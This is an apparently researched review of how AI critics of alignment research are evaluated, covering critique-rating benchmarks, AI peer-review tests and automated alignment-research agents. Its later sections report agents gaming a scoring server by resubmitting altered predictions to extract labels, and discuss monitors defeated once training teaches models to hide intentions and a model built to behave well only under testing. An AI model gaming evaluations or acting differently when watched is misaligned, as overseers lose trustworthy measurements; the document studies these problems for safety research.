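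### How 2025 models ranked the critiques

The paper's main measure of a model's skill is the weighted pairwise ranking error. It takes two critiques of the same position, where the expert gave the better one an overall rating of r₁ and the worse one r₂, and gives the model a penalty:

- 0 if the model also rates the better critique higher,
- (r₁ − r₂) / 2 if the model rates them equally,
- r₁ − r₂ if the model rates the worse critique higher.

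The team averages the penalties for each position, then averages across positions. A model that confuses critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 loses only 0.02. This is sensible because the expert might have rated them the other way round on another day. A model that gave 0.9 to both critiques about Aunt Dahlia would lose 0.5.

Random ratings have an expected error of half the average difference between the critiques in a pair. Their error was 0.173, so the average difference is about 0.35. Dividing a model's error by this average gives the proportion of comparisons the model gets wrong, weighted by the size of the difference. The results below are for models available in September 2025, tested on 255 positions and 856 pairs of critiques.

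| Judge | Ranking error | Weighted share of comparisons wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | 50% |

The margin of error for GPT-5 is ±0.016, so its lead over Opus 4.1 could be chance. It is clearer that newer and larger models from the same company usually did better. Cooper and colleagues had not taken this for granted, because training a model to please its users might have made it a worse judge, and safety training might have made it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which a critic of the research agenda has to be willing to do.

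Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, made little difference. Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The prompt asked every model to work step by step, so the models without extended thinking also wrote out some reasoning. The team's best guess is that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions.

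The ranking error doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are too high. A model could rank ten critiques perfectly but rate them all above 0.8 when none deserved more than 0.2, which would mislead a developer deciding whether any of them justified changing its plans. The average squared error does account for inflated ratings, and on that measure only a few of the best models beat giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

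Models may also score well by recognising who wrote a critique rather than by judging its quality. In this dataset, model-written critiques are mostly weak, and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine it with two other tests into a single score:

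index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

The LMCA part no longer uses the ranking error. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model gets 100 if its ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts'. As with the ranking error, a model's overall generosity doesn't affect the correlation, so adding 0.2 to every rating would leave the score unchanged.

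ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) measures whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 70% chance that Agent N+1 is not scheming, and another copy gives an 80% chance that it is not scheming and will also assess its successor accurately. The two answers can't both be right, because two things can't be more likely to be true together than either one is alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints like this one, of 18 types, and ACCoRD's index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

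This test needs no expert opinion on the questions themselves, but consistency is only a minimum requirement. A model that was mistakenly certain that agents behave the same way in tests as elsewhere could still give perfectly consistent answers.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) covers decisions in which someone can predict the agent's choice or the agent is dealing with copies of itself. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, in which it has put $1 million only if it predicted that you would take the closed box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both, so the index excludes the benchmark's 130 questions about a model's attitudes and counts only 407 questions with a correct answer. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gets 40% of these right. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model,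 gets 98%, so the benchmark now barely distinguishes the best models.

As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score on the index, 73.6 out of 100 with a margin of error of 2.1. Random guessing scores 0. The best achievable score is about 91, because even a perfect judge would not exactly match somewhat noisy ratings. The team estimates from the disagreement among its experts that a perfect judge would get about 85 on LMCA, which has a weight of 0.6, and 100 on the other two parts, so its overall score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

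Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The team loosely estimates that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about August 2027. Once they do, the dataset will no longer show whether a model is better than its human raters or has only learned to imitate them.

Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each company had another model that scored higher on this index. A developer's most capable model may therefore not be its best judge of critiques. Other researchers have also begun to use the dataset. For example, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid risky gambles and used LMCA as one of their checks for side effects (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*).

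### Training a model to judge critiques

Researchers working with LMCA have also used the experts' ratings to train a judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, they started from Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. The final rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4.

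Training a model to write out its reasoning would have required examples of good reasoning about each critique, which take people much longer to produce than a rating. The model did best when trained to spread its probabilities in a bell curve around the expert's rating. This penalised large mistakes more than small ones and stopped the model from expressing a middling rating as an even split between 0 and 9.

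The researchers divided the data into training and test critiques in five ways. Each time, the trained model ranked the test critiques better than the untrained model did. On average, it closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that reasoned before answering, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one of the five divisions, the researchers looked at 100 test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

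| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Average rating, untrained model | Rated 0.9 or higher, untrained | Rated 0.9 or higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model scored bad critiques too highly, especially those written by a model. If the 196 wrong critiques in the earlier example were all like the model-written ones, such a judge would give about 57 of them its highest marks. The team would then have to do most of the reviewing itself to find the real errors.

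Fluent, confident prose may have misled the untrained model. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the team kept some model-written critiques in LMCA because model judges had overrated them, although it did not choose them to fool this particular model.

Harsher marking could help explain the fall to 0%, but not the improved ranking, because giving every critique a lower mark doesn't change the order. To check whether the model had only learned the style of good critiques, the researchers tested it on reworded versions that kept the argument. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, and both models rated the reworded critiques almost the same as the originals. A cue that survives rewording, such as how specific a critique is, could still explain part of the gain.

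The results in Mandarin were less consistent. On translated critiques, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. Too little training may be part of the reason. In one division, the researchers trained the model for twelve passes through the data instead of three, and its ranking error fell from 0.0758 to 0.0532 in English and from 0.0835 to 0.0547 in Mandarin. The untrained model's errors were 0.1106 in English and 0.0980 in Mandarin. The researchers did not repeat the longer training on the other four divisions.

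This judge learned from a few hundred rated critiques, so a developer could build one for its own field. The obvious next step is to train a critic to write critiques that the judge rates highly, but the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. The judge's 0% result comes from critiques that nobody had written to fool it, and a critic trained against the judge might learn to fool it.

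### From rating critiques to criticising an agenda

These results all concern how well models judge arguments, but an agenda critic first has to come up with an objection. Cooper and colleagues also have a method for testing this, in which one model writes a new argument against a position and another rates it after seeing the rubric and experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same position. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate, but they have not yet added this test to the index. Even in this test, the model is given the text it has to attack, so it does not have to find an unstated assumption shared by many papers.

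The rating rules would also give no credit to some of the most useful objections to an agenda. Raters must read a position fairly literally and judge only what it argues for. If people usually defend a claim because they care about some further goal, a critique of that goal has a centrality of 0 unless the position mentions the goal. Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches 90% of the bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, and a critic replies that the developer also plans to train against those intentions, after which the monitor will stop working. The critique would score zero because the paper is still correct, even though it identifies a conflict between two parts of the plan that could make the plan fail.

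A critique does get credit for attacking an unstated assumption that the position depends on. If the same paper concluded that the monitor would make Agent N+1 safe to deploy, the critic's reply would get full credit.

The definition of centrality could apply to a whole body of research if the position were the overall safety assessment. In the earlier example, ten papers on one theory raise the chance that Agent N+1 is not scheming from 50% to 99.9%. A critique that refutes one paper lowers the chance to 99.8%, which removes about 0.2% of the increase, so its centrality is 0.002. A critique that refutes the shared theory removes all of the increase, so its centrality is 1. Such a dataset would need positions that summarise many results, and experts who had read enough of the underlying work to rate the critiques. This reading would take each expert far longer than 15 minutes.

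LMCA also gives no extra credit for originality. Raters imagine they have never seen the critique before, so an old objection scores as highly as a new one of the same quality. This is a fair way to measure a judge, but a critic could score very well by repeating what the field already knows. A developer would mainly want one to find what the field has missed.

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 release, so the ratings depend heavily on her. Her colleagues' ratings suggest that her judgements are not unusual within the group, but their 2025 paper acknowledges that other raters might have disagreed for different reasons. Cooper and her colleagues all work on similar questions, and some of the positions come from their own writing. Because the score measures agreement with the group, a model that rated every critique as they do would reach the ceiling while rejecting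 any correct objection that the whole group finds unconvincing.

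## Experiments on finding known flaws in research

Several teams have tested AI reviewers on papers with errors the teams already knew about. This lets them count how many of those errors a reviewer finds and, with more difficulty, how many of its complaints are right. Expert ratings can be used to check whether a model judges a critique as experts do, but not to measure how many flaws a critic overlooks, because nobody knows how many flaws the work contains.

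### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark built from 83 papers published since 2024. Some were preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of a critical error. Others had drawn criticism on PubPeer, a website for anonymous comments on published research. The team kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these 91 errors, 59 had led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

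Each model received a whole paper, including the figures, and had to list every error and its location, with no hint about where to look. The best model of spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. No other model found more than about 10%. Results varied a lot with the type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

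Almost all of the 91 errors are execution errors, and only two concern the set-up of an experiment, such as a missing control. This is partly because of how the team collected them. They excluded errors that a reader could detect only with material from outside the paper, as well as disputes that the authors had not conceded. Authors who carefully measured the wrong thing would seldom admit it in reply to an anonymous comment, so such papers were unlikely to be included.

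Newer systems do much better on part of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Google's reviewing system on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from the benchmark, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. The system found about 90% of the errors, and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half. The paper compares these results with o3's score of 21.1%, but that score covers the whole benchmark, including the duplicated figures, so the improvement on equations and proofs must be smaller than the comparison suggests. Models trained since 2024 may also have read the public notices explaining why the papers were withdrawn.

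### Errors that researchers plant

Planting errors in recent papers makes such leaks less likely. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, in astrophysics and machine-learning papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model they tested. Citation errors, for instance, ranged from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion. The best system for each field found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The strongest systems also caught more than half of the subtle errors.

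Detailed instructions helped Claude Code find more errors, even though they did not reveal where the errors were. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check. It could run code in both cases, but it wrote 21 longer scripts to check the papers under the detailed instructions and none under the short request. An AI critic of a research agenda might also leave its tools unused unless someone tells it what to check.

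The team left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because these have no clear right answer. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) covered a slightly wider range of errors, including reversed cause and effect, misinterpreted results and p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). They tested models alone and inside OpenAIReview, a program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. The program gives the model a list of things to check in each passage but does not tell it which passages contain errors. The table shows the share of errors that GPT-5.5 found in 24 papers from eight fields.

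| Kind of error | Example | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | Reversed cause and effect | 67% | 85% |
| Claim | A false statement about a result | 67% | 83% |
| Reasoning | A circular argument | 60% | 70% |
| Local mathematics | A flipped sign | 46% | 47% |

Together, the six models that the team ran in OpenAIReview found 83% of all the errors, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5.

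GPT-5.5 did better on errors in design and claims than on flipped signs, which is encouraging. But a language model wrote the errors, and models may find it easier to spot mistakes that other models invent than the mistakes that matter most to experts. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 to be real, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The scoring also required a reviewer to quote the altered passage. A reversed causal claim is close to a framing error, but it appears in one place and usually conflicts with the rest of the paper. An assumption shared by everyone in a field may not be stated in any sentence or contradicted by anything nearby.

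### Errors of omission

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error. The list includes failures of construct validity, where a measure doesn't capture what it is supposed to measure. In alignment research, whether an honesty test measures honesty is a question of construct validity, so such errors are framing errors on the scale of a single paper.

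Litvak's first set of errors was too easy to find, so he began deleting information as well as altering it. From one paper he removed a statistical transformation that the analysis needed, and from another a sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the authors' statements about registering their plans in advance and reporting every measure. A careful reviewer would ask whether there were other measures, but none of the systems did. Litvak relates this to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models were poor at identifying deleted text even when they had both the original and the edited document.

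The pattern rests on only seven errors, and Litvak, who built the test with help from Claude, did not check all 100 by hand. Still, it is a bad sign for agenda critics, because many framing errors are omissions. If a laboratory has no project on whether its agents can assess their successors, its agenda will contain no faulty sentence about that question. Because psychology papers follow conventions, a checklist can prompt a reviewer to look for a missing disclosure, but no such checklist exists for the questions that an alignment agenda ought to contain.

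### Counting false alarms

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. He did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct, so the study measures recall but not precision. At five minutes each, reading all the comments would take about 43 hours. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments, so a high recall score may partly reflect the number of comments a system made.

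*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that some papers already contain real mistakes, so an automated measure of precision that counts every complaint not matching a planted error as false would penalise a system for finding one. Son and colleagues counted any complaint outside SPOT's list of errors as false, but concluded from case studies that models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list.

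Zubeldia and colleagues instead ran the reviewers on unaltered papers and used other models and some mechanical checks to assess each definite complaint. For most systems, less than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often. In the stronger systems, 30% of them were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues.

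In SPOT, about 94% of the best model's complaints counted as false. A year later, in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, fewer than 10% did. Better models and different scoring each explain some of the change. SPOT counts a complaint as false unless it matches a known error, while Zubeldia and colleagues count it as false only if the assessors are sure it is wrong. Most objections to a research agenda would be neither confirmed nor refuted, so the same critic could appear useless under the first rule and excellent under the second.

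Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. The team used a language model to classify the likely cause of each dislike, and it attributed about 39% to false alarms and 17% to trivial points. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the votes may not be representative.

The same study compared AI and human reviews of machine-learning papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty or scope. This suggests that AI reviewers seldom make the kind of comment an agenda critic would need to make. However, OpenAIReview puts its general remarks in a separate section, which the researchers excluded, and its instructions for detailed comments focus on individual passages. A system with different instructions might comment more on a paper as a whole.

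### Finding the right reason

A critic can correctly judge that a solution is flawed but misidentify the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately, using worked solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (an invented language with strict grammar). Experts confirmed the solutions or marked their errors, most of which were execution errors. Models from 2024 and 2025 were asked whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. They were not told where the errors were.

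On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether solutions were flawed, but worse at identifying the errors. On medical questions chosen to be hard for models, the best model identified 80% of the errors, while a single clinician identified 34%.

The hardest task involved arguments about whether a computer program worked. Each argument had a correct conclusion but faulty reasoning. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. Some of the difficulty may come from the task itself, since the experts often disagreed with one another. Even so, the result suggests that a true conclusion makes faulty reasoning harder to notice.

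Recchia and colleagues add that scalable oversight research has mostly measured whether judges reach the correct verdict, with much less attention to whether they find the actual error. A test of an agenda critic should also score the critic's reason for its verdict, since a laboratory needs that reason to decide what to change.

Having a correct solution also helps models find errors. When o3 received both a correct and a flawed solution to the science questions, it located the first error 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without the correct solution. An AI system critiquing a research agenda has no correct agenda to compare it with.

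### Critiques of alignment experiments

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) collected about 360 research proposals from two training programmes for alignment researchers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read each proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model standing in for a human expert, then reported on the plan's strengths and weaknesses and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 meant to represent the work of a median alignment researcher.

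Ye and Benton trained Haiku on Opus's scores of its plans, which raised those scores by 18 points. When they instead used scores from another copy of Haiku with the same grading instructions as Opus, Haiku achieved only 39% of that gain before its plans began to get worse by Opus's standard. As Goodhart's law would predict, Haiku had learned to satisfy the weak judge in ways that did not satisfy the stronger one. When Ye and Benton used Opus's written feedback to retrain the weak judge as Haiku trained, Haiku reached the full 18-point gain with a tenth as many Opus reviews.

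The study did not test whether Opus's criticisms were correct. Nobody had planted flaws in the plans, and no human expert checked the reports, so the 18 points are evidence only that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus prefers. Opus also had little reason to look for framing errors. It was told to be suspicious of claims in the plan, but it was also told that the proposal was expert work and that plans should be judged by progress towards the proposal's goals. An excellent first experiment could therefore score highly even if the proposal was misguided.

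Researchers could test whether the critic notices flaws in framing by altering 30 of the proposals so that what they measure doesn't match their goal. For example, one proposal might aim to reduce deception in ordinary use but measure it only on questions that are obviously tests. Researchers would then give the critic altered and unaltered proposals with equally competent plans, and check whether it identified the mismatch in the altered ones or criticized only details such as sample size.

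### Whether critiques help people

A critic is useful only if it helps its readers make better decisions, as OpenAI's 2022 critic of summaries did. Recchia and colleagues describe another 2022 experiment, in which people who could consult a language model answered exam and reading-comprehension questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. Both experiments used fairly simple tasks, and people could check much of the advice against the text or their own knowledge.

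Scientific conferences have begun trying AI reviews on a larger scale, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the early results as promising. One trial, at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, included tests on papers with planted errors. But according to a comparison by Zubeldia and colleagues, the trial's evaluation did not measure false alarms on unaltered papers, so it provides little evidence of how often reviewers would have to deal with bad advice.

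*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them what was wrong. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, they could not be expected to catch subtle ones. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might. The closest attempt the author knows of is a study in which several interpretability teams, who examine the inner workings of models, investigated a model that other researchers had tampered with.

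A version of that experiment could include AI critiques. Some researchers would review the faulty work alone, some with a correct critique, and some with an equally fluent critique that was wrong. Without the last group, the experiment couldn't test whether people also accept bad advice that sounds good.

### Designs for testing an agenda critic

Bowkis and colleagues list research projects that need hard judgements with known answers. They suggest finding these judgements in tasks that experts can judge and other people cannot, and in research completed after a model's training cutoff. A third option is their exercise with errors hidden in a collection of papers. None of these was designed to test an AI that critiques a research agenda, but each could test part of that work.

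**Tasks that only experts can judge.** Suppose a plan for a cancer trial measures whether a drug shrinks tumours, when the goal is to help patients live longer. Specialists know that shrinkage is a poor guide to survival for this cancer, so the plan has a framing error much like the use of a bad alignment proxy. Researchers could show the plan to computer scientists, giving half of them the correct critique and the other half one that wrongly attacks how the trial assigns patients to treatments. They could then check the computer scientists' judgments against what the specialists know.

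This design would measure the acceptance rates for real and wrong critiques, which were made-up figures of 80% and 10% in the earlier calculation about 200 critiques. It would also show whether a debate between AI systems improves these rates. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% in the acceptance rate for wrong critiques would take more than 400 judgements of wrong critiques in each group at the usual statistical standards. The design would provide much less evidence about whether a critic can discover a framing error, because the critic may already have read about tumour shrinkage in medical journals.

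**Errors hidden in a body of papers.** An error planted by altering one sentence often clashes with the surrounding text, which makes it easier to find. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* recommends planting errors that are mathematically consistent but physically wrong, such as applying a formula outside the conditions where it holds. Researchers could extend this idea to a whole body of research by training a small model to behave well whenever its input resembles a test, then having agents conduct 20 careful studies of its honesty. Each study would be sound, with no falsified results, but all 20 would rest on the false assumption that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Another 20 studies, on a copy without the special training, would serve as a control.

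The control matters because a critic can learn to raise a fashionable objection every time. Suppose researchers build ten pairs of collections like this and give them to two critics, with these results:

| | Objects to the assumption when it is false | Objects to the assumption when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Critic B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Critic A objects to 90% of the false assumptions and 80% of the true ones, so its objections are weak evidence that an assumption is false. If a developer starts with a 50% chance that the assumption is false, an objection from A raises this only to 53%. Critic B objects to 50% of the false assumptions and 10% of the true ones, so its objection raises the chance to 83%. A's objections could still be fair, since nobody had tested the assumption in either case. The researchers should therefore ask each critic how likely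 the assumption is to be false, and what in the papers supports that estimate.

The same materials could test criticism of a safety case. An agent would use the 20 studies to argue that the model is safe to deploy, and the critic would list reasons the argument might fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. The researchers would check how high the planted defeater ranked, since a developer may have time to investigate only the first few. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reviewed the company's alignment assessments, but the assessments had no planted defeaters, so we can't tell from the reviews what Mythos Preview overlooked.

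### A worked back-test

The remaining design compares an AI critic's proposals with the changes a laboratory later made to its agenda. A hypothetical laboratory's agenda in June 2024 included the two chain-of-thought projects from the running example, the training and the monitor. After Baker and colleagues published their result in 2025, the laboratory merged the projects. By 2026 it had made four other changes in response to evidence. A back-test would test whether an AI critic could have called for these five changes in 2024.

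1. The researchers collect the agenda and the papers it cites exactly as they stood in June 2024. They write down the five later changes and the evidence for each.
2. They choose a model whose training data end before that month, and give it no access to the internet.
3. They ask it for 20 objections. Each must name a passage or a missing question, explain how the failure would happen, and describe an observation that would confirm it. The request does not mention chains of thought or say that the agenda later changed.
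4. They ask the same model for another 20 objections after showing it only the agenda's title and goal. This list shows how many changes it can anticipate from general knowledge of the field.
5. They mix the two lists. Judges who do not know which list an objection came from decide whether it anticipates any of the five changes.

To get credit for the merger, the critic would have to explain that training against visible intentions teaches a model to hide them, so the monitor will miss the intentions it was built to detect. It would get no credit for objecting only that monitoring might be unreliable.

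Suppose the objections to the full agenda anticipate three of the five changes, and the general list anticipates one. This result from one agenda wouldn't settle whether the critic succeeded, because a general list with a 20% chance of anticipating each change independently would get at least three right about 6% of the time. Anticipating 30 of 50 changes across ten agendas, against ten for the general list, would be strong evidence of success.

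Precision takes more care to calculate because some objections may be unsettled. Of the other 17 objections, perhaps two were right although the laboratory never acted on them, six were wrong, and nine remain unsettled. The critic's precision is then between 25% (5 of 20) and 70% (14 of 20), depending on how the unsettled ones are resolved. Reporting both figures is more honest than counting all 17 as false alarms.

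Several things would spoil the test:

- **The model has seen the future.** Some later text may have entered its training, because developers often keep training a model after they collect the main body of data. Researchers can ask it about events after June 2024, although a wrong answer does not prove that it knows nothing about them.
- **The documents have changed.** A web page from 2024 may contain later corrections, comments or links. A single link to a 2025 paper on hidden intentions could give away the answer.
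- **Somebody had already made the objection.** If a forum post from 2023 warned that this kind of training would hide bad intentions, the critic may simply be repeating it. That is useful to a laboratory that ignored the warning, but it does not show that the critic can see past the field's assumptions. Researchers should score changes with earlier written warnings separately.
- **Every agenda in the test turned out to be wrong.** A critic that condemns everything would then do well. The test needs agendas that have survived, too, and the critic must not know which are which.
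- **The changes had other causes.** Laboratories drop projects because money runs out or staff leave. Counting such a change as a corrected error would reward a critic for predicting budgets.
- **Judges match too generously.** People who know how the story ended can read a precise warning into a vague sentence. This is why each objection must describe a mechanism and an observation.
- **Nobody has found the error yet.** History can supply only the framing errors that people eventually noticed, and these are probably easier to notice than the rest. A critic that caught all of them could still share a blind spot with the whole field.
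- **The model is too old.** Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, because more research has finished since their training data ended. But a poor result from a model trained on data up to early 2024 says little about models of late 2026. Newer models have fewer finished revisions to predict, so researchers would have to repeat the test as each generation ages and watch whether the results improve.

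## What automated researchers have done so far

AI agents have carried out some alignment research from start to finish. In two Anthropic projects, people chose the problem and the scoring metric, and agents looked for methods. A third project, led from Princeton University, gave agents open-ended questions with no score to optimise. None of these agents had any of the four roles proposed for an agenda critic, but the projects still show what agents do when their question is flawed.

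### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's labels train a stronger one. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, shared findings and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a score. The score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels.

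Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so could tune their methods to the test.

Performance on new tasks is better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, double the human baseline for coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. They suspect their simple implementation was part of the reason.

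The agents did better when they started with different research directions. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no directions and soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team scored a little under three times the human baseline, so below 0.69. With only one team in each condition, some of the difference may be luck.

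In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas for the agents in advance, and the results were much worse. That pool, too, leaned heavily towards self-training. Copies of one model evidently don't pursue varied ideas on their own, and asking the model for more ideas didn't fix that. This somewhat supports assigning each AI critic a different assumption to attack.

### Flaws that the agents exploited

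The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. In the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up.

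Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, and none of them had predicted these tricks. Each trick amounts to a correct criticism of the evaluation. A high score in mathematics was supposed to mean that weak supervision had drawn out what the strong model knows, but the agent found that a high score could have another cause. This is a framing error in a single benchmark. The agent exploited the flaw, and Wen and colleagues mention no agent that raised such a flaw as an objection.

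In response, the researchers let agents optimise only on the chat task and kept mathematics and coding to test whether methods transferred. The agents therefore changed the research design, but only because people examined what they had done. A developer might get the same information with less effort by rewarding agents for reporting loopholes.

Reports of this kind would be easy to check, because anyone can run the trick and see the score rise. They would not cover doubts about the purpose of the exercise, because an agent can't discover those by gaming the score. For example, someone might argue that a small model's mistakes about chatbot replies are nothing like the mistakes people will make when they supervise a superhuman system.

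### Ten failures with fixed benchmarks

Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten alignment failures. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents could not train on a stronger model's outputs. They optimised for three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden to test whether the methods generalised.

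For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In an earlier edition, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best method achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. The current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

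For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The research team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the best agent method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

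The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents saw their scores and tried again, and their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The human researchers submitted a plan and never saw its score. Some of their ideas scored zero only because the training damaged the model's general abilities too much, and a second attempt with less training might have fixed that. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts by agents.

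### Why human starting ideas made little difference

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They started each of 30 new runs from one human idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers.

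That seems a reasonable reading for choosing methods on these benchmarks, although the evidence on individual failures is thin. Only one pair of runs covered power seeking, and seven covered jailbreaks. The human ideas may also have added little to what the agents would have found themselves. Both groups read the same literature survey. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. When AI judges rated novelty out of 100, the human ideas averaged 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods.

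Giving a team several human ideas at once did not help either. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues compared teams whose five agents started from five different human ideas, teams that shared one idea, and teams that had none. They sorted every proposal into one of eight families of method and measured variety with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of recent proposals in family i. H is 0 if every proposal is in one family and 3 if the eight families have equal shares. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, about as varied as using 3.7 families equally, and teams with one idea started at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is what you get if 92% of proposals are in one family and 8% in another. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, by less than the margin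 of error.

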